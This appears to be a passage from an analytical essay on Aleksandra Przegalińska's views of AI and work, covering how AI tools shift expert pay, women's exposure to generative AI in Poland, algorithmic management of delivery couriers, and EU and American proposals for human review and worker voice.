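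Suppose lawyers in a city charge €300 to review a commercial contract, while paralegals earn €100 for the same hours of simpler work. A new tool costs €20 per contract and lets paralegals review contracts as well as lawyers can. A paralegal now gains by taking on a review at any price above €120. If there are plenty of paralegals, they will undercut one another until the price is close to €120. A lawyer then gets about €120 for a review that used to bring in €300, and has to do about two and a half times as many to earn the same.

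Clients save €180 on each contract. After paying for the tool, the paralegals earn about €100, the same as before. They gain only if something, such as a licence, limits their number. If the price settled at €200, a paralegal would keep €180 and the lawyer would lose a third of the old fee. Pay becomes more equal in both cases, but in the first case only because the lawyers earn less.

A tool that creates new tasks can instead increase demand for human expertise. For example, software could read every contract a company has signed and mark the clauses that a new law might invalidate. Nobody offered this service before because it would have taken too many hours, so judging the marked clauses is new work for lawyers. The benefit lasts only until AI can make those judgments too, which could be soon because AI is improving so quickly.

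Przegalińska has a good reply on behalf of non-experts. Many small businesses could never afford a €300 review and signed their contracts unread. If the price falls to €120, some of them will pay for one, and the extra demand will create work. High fees can also reflect rules that keep capable people out of a profession, and a tool that weakens such rules may be fair even if insiders earn less. Her remarks to Lauterbach were about who can enter a field, and she did not promise that everyone's pay would rise.

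But the distinction exposes a gap in her case for collaborative AI. A levelling tool can work closely with a person, ask questions and leave the decisions to the user, and still reduce what experts earn. In her own marketing experiment, participants, most of whom had no marketing background, wrote much better plans with such an assistant than without one. An employer could take that result as a reason to have a general manager plan the next campaign instead of hiring a marketer. She came close to raising this problem when she told Lauterbach that some organisations might want to simulate a chief technology officer they could not afford to hire. She wondered how the simulated officer's advice would affect human teams, but did not discuss how it would affect the salaries of real technology officers.

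### Who is most exposed?

In 2017 Przegalińska expected automation to threaten men more than women in the short run, but figures for exposure to generative AI are higher for women.

The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, published an index in 2025 that scores occupations by how many of their tasks generative AI could do. Clerical jobs scored highest. Worldwide, 4.7% of women's jobs were in the most exposed category, compared with 2.4% of men's. In high-income countries, the figures were 9.6% and 3.5%. Several of the same researchers also studied the effects on Poland in *Generatywna sztuczna inteligencja a polski rynek pracy* (Troszyński, Berg and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Polish state research institute NASK.

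Poland has a similar gap. The labour minister, Agnieszka Dziemianowicz-Bąk (2025), told a member of parliament in a written reply that 28% of working women and 17% of working men were in the 20 occupations most exposed to AI. These shares are much larger than the ILO's because the 20 occupations cover more jobs than the ILO's top category.

Przegalińska's rule that machines would take over routine work first has held up better than her conclusion about women. Grabowska's list of exposed tasks includes processing documents, entering data, invoicing and answering repetitive enquiries, which are all routine office work. Przegalińska's forecast for caring jobs looks sound, because care work still depends heavily on physical presence and personal contact. But many women can work in exposed jobs as clerks while many others work in safe jobs as nurses, and women's average exposure depends on both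 groups.

Her forecast also covered only "a short horizon", and generative AI was not in mass use until five years later. Industrial robots may well have threatened more men than women in the meantime. Grabowska points out that robots still affect routine manual work, so factory workers are still at risk now that office workers are too.

A job can also be exposed to AI without the worker being likely to lose it. This is partly why Grabowska refused to apply to Poland an Israeli ministry's estimate that AI could threaten a quarter of Israel's jobs. In her reply, Dziemianowicz-Bąk gave an estimate that AI could automate 4.1% of jobs and augment 13.7%. The larger share for augmentation is favourable to Przegalińska's position, although augmentation can also lead to job losses.

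Women may face a second disadvantage if keeping a job depends on using AI well. In the ClickMeeting survey, 57% of women and 43% of men said they had trouble keeping up with AI. The gap may partly reflect men's reluctance to admit difficulty, since the survey measured how people felt, not their skills. Age made much less difference. Among people aged 18 to 24, the group most affected by weaker entry-level hiring, 47% reported trouble keeping up, compared with 48% of those over 50.

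## Monitoring, algorithmic management, platform work and her policy proposals

Software can also take over the work of a manager. For example, a courier in Warsaw might deliver restaurant meals through an app that offers her shifts, sends her orders, tracks her phone along the route and turns customers' ratings into a score. If her score falls too far, she gets worse shifts or loses her account. Her job is platform labour, paid work that people get through an app or website that also controls how they do it. The scheduling, tracking and rating are algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers.

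The app has automated the courier's supervisor's tasks but not the courier's own. Przegalińska's case for collaborative AI is about people who use AI to do a task, but the app manages the courier more than it helps her do her job.

The Center for Labor and Just Economy's *Worker Power and Voice in the AI Response* (2024) explains that when a company replaces supervisors with software, workers lose the person they would have asked to change a rule or correct a mistake. Rideshare drivers complain that they can hardly ever reach a human being, even to dispute their pay.

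Most of the center's examples come from Amazon. One warehouse system measured each worker's productivity and issued dismissal notices automatically. Workers who spent too long "off task" received warnings, and some reported that they could not use the toilet without risking one. New America's *We Need More Worker Voice When Implementing AI* (2024) adds that Amazon had delivery drivers sign consent forms that let it track whether they yawned or drank coffee at the wheel. The center relies mainly on press and online articles from 2019 to 2022, which illustrate what employers can do but don't establish how common these practices are.

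### What she has written on tracking and platforms

Przegalińska deals most directly with tracking in her short book *Wearable Technologies in Organizations* (2019), which covers devices that people wear at work and that can record their movements or bodily signals. According to the publisher's description, she treats such technology as a driver of collaboration but also examines its problems, including addiction, lost efficiency and harm to privacy, autonomy and solidarity. Tracking staff can therefore make their work worse as well as reduce their privacy. For example, a courier loses concentration if her phone buzzes with new offers while she is cycling through traffic.

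Tracking can weaken solidarity by revealing who talks to whom. Couriers may avoid meeting if they suspect that their employer can see them. The Center for Labor and a Just Economy warns that location data from warehouse wristbands could expose relationships between workers. It also reports that Amazon-owned Whole Foods used data analysis to predict which of its shops were most likely to unionise.

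These problems remain. Researchers at the University of Surrey found that employees often do not know what happens to the data their devices collect. One of them, Sebastiano Massaro, said wearables could warn of rising stress before burnout or of hazards before an accident, but that without safeguards, support can become hard to distinguish from dangerous surveillance. NTU Singapore's *The Future of Work Might Be on Your Wrist* (2026) lists privacy and data governance among employers' major challenges. The Surrey team recommends informed consent, among other safeguards, but consent does little to protect a courier who gets no orders unless she shares her location.

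*Collaborative Society* (2020), which Przegalińska wrote with Dariusz Jemielniak, is mainly about how people cooperate through networked technology, for instance on citizen science projects. It also covers the "sharing economy" and how companies took over that label. When a company describes paid deliveries as sharing, it is harder to see that the courier is working and that the company sets the terms. Working conditions are a side issue in the book, however.

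Przegalińska has written about tracking and about platforms, but much less about platform labour, such as how an app sets a courier's pay or closes their account. Her experiments on collaboration don't cover this either, since the participants were students, managers and employees in fields such as consulting.

### Thresholds for human control

Her most useful idea for the courier is that, for choices that matter, people should watch the decision process and settle where code may decide and where a person must, "with all the responsibilities attached". She proposed this in a February 2024 interview, when Lauterbach asked how people would keep their agency. She said it is easy to "fall into pessimistic determinism" and conclude that "we will be just managed by technology", with people simply trusting its recommendations on crucial decisions. She did not mind such trust for trivial choices,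 such as a nearby restaurant. She also hoped for interfaces that give users more agency, like those she had seen in healthcare projects, and expected new jobs in explaining AI systems.

She said her team at Harvard built its chatbot around thresholds for when the AI has to ask more questions and when it has to hand a task back to the user. A delivery app could use the same method to handle suspected fake deliveries. It could close a courier's account when fraud was almost certain, ask the courier for an explanation when it was less certain, and pass the hardest cases to a manager.

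The difficulty is who sets the threshold for review. Suppose a manager's review costs the company €10 and always uncovers the truth. Wrongly closing an account costs the company €100 to recruit another courier, and costs the courier €2,000 in lost income. The company saves money by reviewing only cases with more than a 10% chance of a mistake, since 10% of €100 is €10. If it also counted the courier's loss, it would review every case with more than about a 0.5% chance. A courier with a 5% chance of being innocent would get a review only under the second rule.

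A chatbot's bad answer usually harms the person who gets the task back, but in algorithmic management the company controls the system and the courier suffers most of the harm from its mistakes. Thresholds can protect the courier only if someone makes the company take that harm into account.

### What EU law gives the courier

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, does some of this. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, and what the courier in Warsaw can demand depends on the Polish implementing legislation.

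Under the directive, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close the worker's account, so the company could no longer save the €10. The company must also give her written reasons for the decision and reply within two weeks if she asks for a review. It may not process data about her emotional state or private conversations, collect data about her while she is off work, or use data to predict whether she will join a union.

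These rules meet Przegalińska's demand for human responsibility in the decisions that matter most to the courier, and they address much of the concern about privacy. They do less for autonomy, because the app may still choose the courier's orders and calculate her score, provided that the company explains how the system works and has people oversee it. Human decisions can also become a formality if, for example, a manager has to confirm 240 closures in an eight-hour day, which leaves two minutes for each.

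The directive also makes it easier for the courier to claim employee rights. If the facts show that the company directs and controls her work, courts and authorities must presume that she is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. Platforms must inform and consult employees' representatives before introducing or substantially changing automated monitoring or decision-making systems. They must also give people who work through them a way to contact one another privately, which helps couriers who never share a workplace.

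The directive gives none of this to a warehouse employee whose employer is not a platform, even if similar software manages him. The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, applies more widely. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that infers workers' emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. That exception could allow some of the uses Massaro described, such as detecting danger before an accident.

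The Act also classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers as high-risk. Employers who use it must tell workers beforehand and have competent people oversee it. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. The directive is more useful to the courier because its rules on closing accounts are more specific.

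Poland's national commission on AI development and safety had begun to receive complaints by late September 2026, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026). Its chair, Pamela Krzypkowska, told the newspaper that people stand behind AI's "black boxes" and cannot shift responsibility for them onto the technology. Przegalińska similarly wants people to answer for important decisions.

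### Her policy proposals

In 2019 Przegalińska wrote a briefing for the European Parliament, *State of the art and future of artificial intelligence*. Her later public suggestions mostly concern design and education. In 2023 she called for care over the pace and uses of automation and doubted that a generous basic income would be introduced. In 2024 she also suggested the thresholds, insisted on human responsibility, and noted with approval that European regulation was drawing attention to who makes decisions.

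She told Lauterbach that people would need technological literacy and the ability to explain complex ideas to a wide audience. She also said "soft skills are back", meaning abilities such as understanding how a team works. She worried that Polish schools were too competitive to teach teamwork well. She told personnel managers to plan for AI's effects across the organisation, because companies still treated AI as a separate department's business. She leads EUonAIR, an alliance of European universities working to bring AI into higher education.

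These aims are sensible, but a government could not enforce them as they stand. A rule on human responsibility would have to specify which decisions need a person, what that person must check and what happens to a company that skips the check. Przegalińska does not specify these details in her interviews.

She gained a more direct route to government in February 2026, when Prime Minister Donald Tusk appointed her to his Future Council. gov.pl's *Future Council* (2026) describes a body of scientists and business people who will look for new sources of growth under the finance minister, Andrzej Domański. The members include the heads of Klarna, an online payments company, and ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. The announcement lists no trade union representatives and contains no proposal from Przegalińska.

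The council's seven legal tasks also don't include improving working conditions, for couriers or anyone else. The order that formally set up the council, Monitor Polski's *Zarządzenie nr 26 Prezesa Rady Ministrów w sprawie Rady Przyszłości* (2026), lists tasks such as helping universities to produce more intellectual property, bringing research to market faster and using public procurement to create demand for innovation. The list isn't exhaustive, though, and the chairman can create working groups and invite outside experts, so Przegalińska could raise algorithmic management if he agreed.

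### Workers who have no say

Most of her suggestions depend on designers, teachers and managers. A critic can object that good design and training do little for workers who have no say in how their employer introduces AI. The courier could be trained in using AI and still be unable to change how heavily the app penalises a late delivery. The company could also design the app to ask for the courier's explanation, then ignore the answer.

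The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* reports that many workers welcome AI tools that reduce repetitive tasks or ease burnout, but resist employers who introduce AI without asking how it will affect their workload, safety or pay. Workers can hardly influence a system if they do not know what it does. New America cites a survey in which 78% of corporate officers said their companies already used AI, while 54% of employees had "no idea" how their companies used it.

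The Center for Labor and a Just Economy makes nine recommendations for American law, several of which would give workers a say in decisions. In every workplace where AI monitors people or makes decisions about their jobs, workers would elect an "AI impact monitor". The monitor, who could be a colleague or someone from a union, would have paid time for training and a right to information about the software in a form workers can understand. If an algorithm dismissed someone, the monitor could demand an explanation from a human manager before the dismissal became final. Representatives of workers and employers would also negotiate minimum standards for each industry.

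The center wants unions to be able to bargain over whether an employer introduces AI at all. American employers can generally decide the direction of the business alone and have to bargain only over the effects. The European directive entitles the courier's representatives to information and consultation, but the company can go ahead despite their objections. A duty to bargain is stronger, but it does not force an employer to agree, and only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union. The elected monitors are partly a response to that weakness.

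Many couriers would not get even these rights if the law treated them as independent contractors. The center therefore proposes that the law presume a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things: that it does not control her, that her work lies outside its usual business, and that she runs an independent trade. A meal delivery company would struggle to prove that delivering meals lies outside its usual business. The center would also extend the new protections to some genuine contractors, so that companies could not avoid these protections by changing their business model.

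The document does not mention Przegalińska, and her post at the center is not evidence that she supports these measures. Chang and Burke, who work there, report that Michelle Miller leads its work on AI and workers. In her 2024 interview with Lauterbach, Przegalińska came closest to the subject when she praised her co-author Richard Freeman. She said he had advised Poland's Solidarity movement on forming unions, and she called his thinking about how AI can help people in their jobs "highly inspirational". She did not call for unions to bargain over AI.

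She can fairly reply that workers cannot make good use of a say if they don't understand the technology. The center's plan also depends on training, because a monitor who cannot interpret a rating system will not notice when it is unfair. Employers may also have reasons to listen. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* cites research in which workplaces with high trust, autonomy and investment in skills got better results from AI. Even so, it concludes that legal minimum standards and collective bargaining are needed to push employers in that direction. A platform that can replace a courier within a day has less to gain from workers' trust than a hospital does.

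Przegalińska's thresholds could be useful in such negotiations. European law already requires a person to decide whether the courier loses her account, but the app can still give her worse shifts automatically. The courier's representatives could negotiate how likely it must be that a late delivery was her fault before the app does so, and when she must be consulted first.
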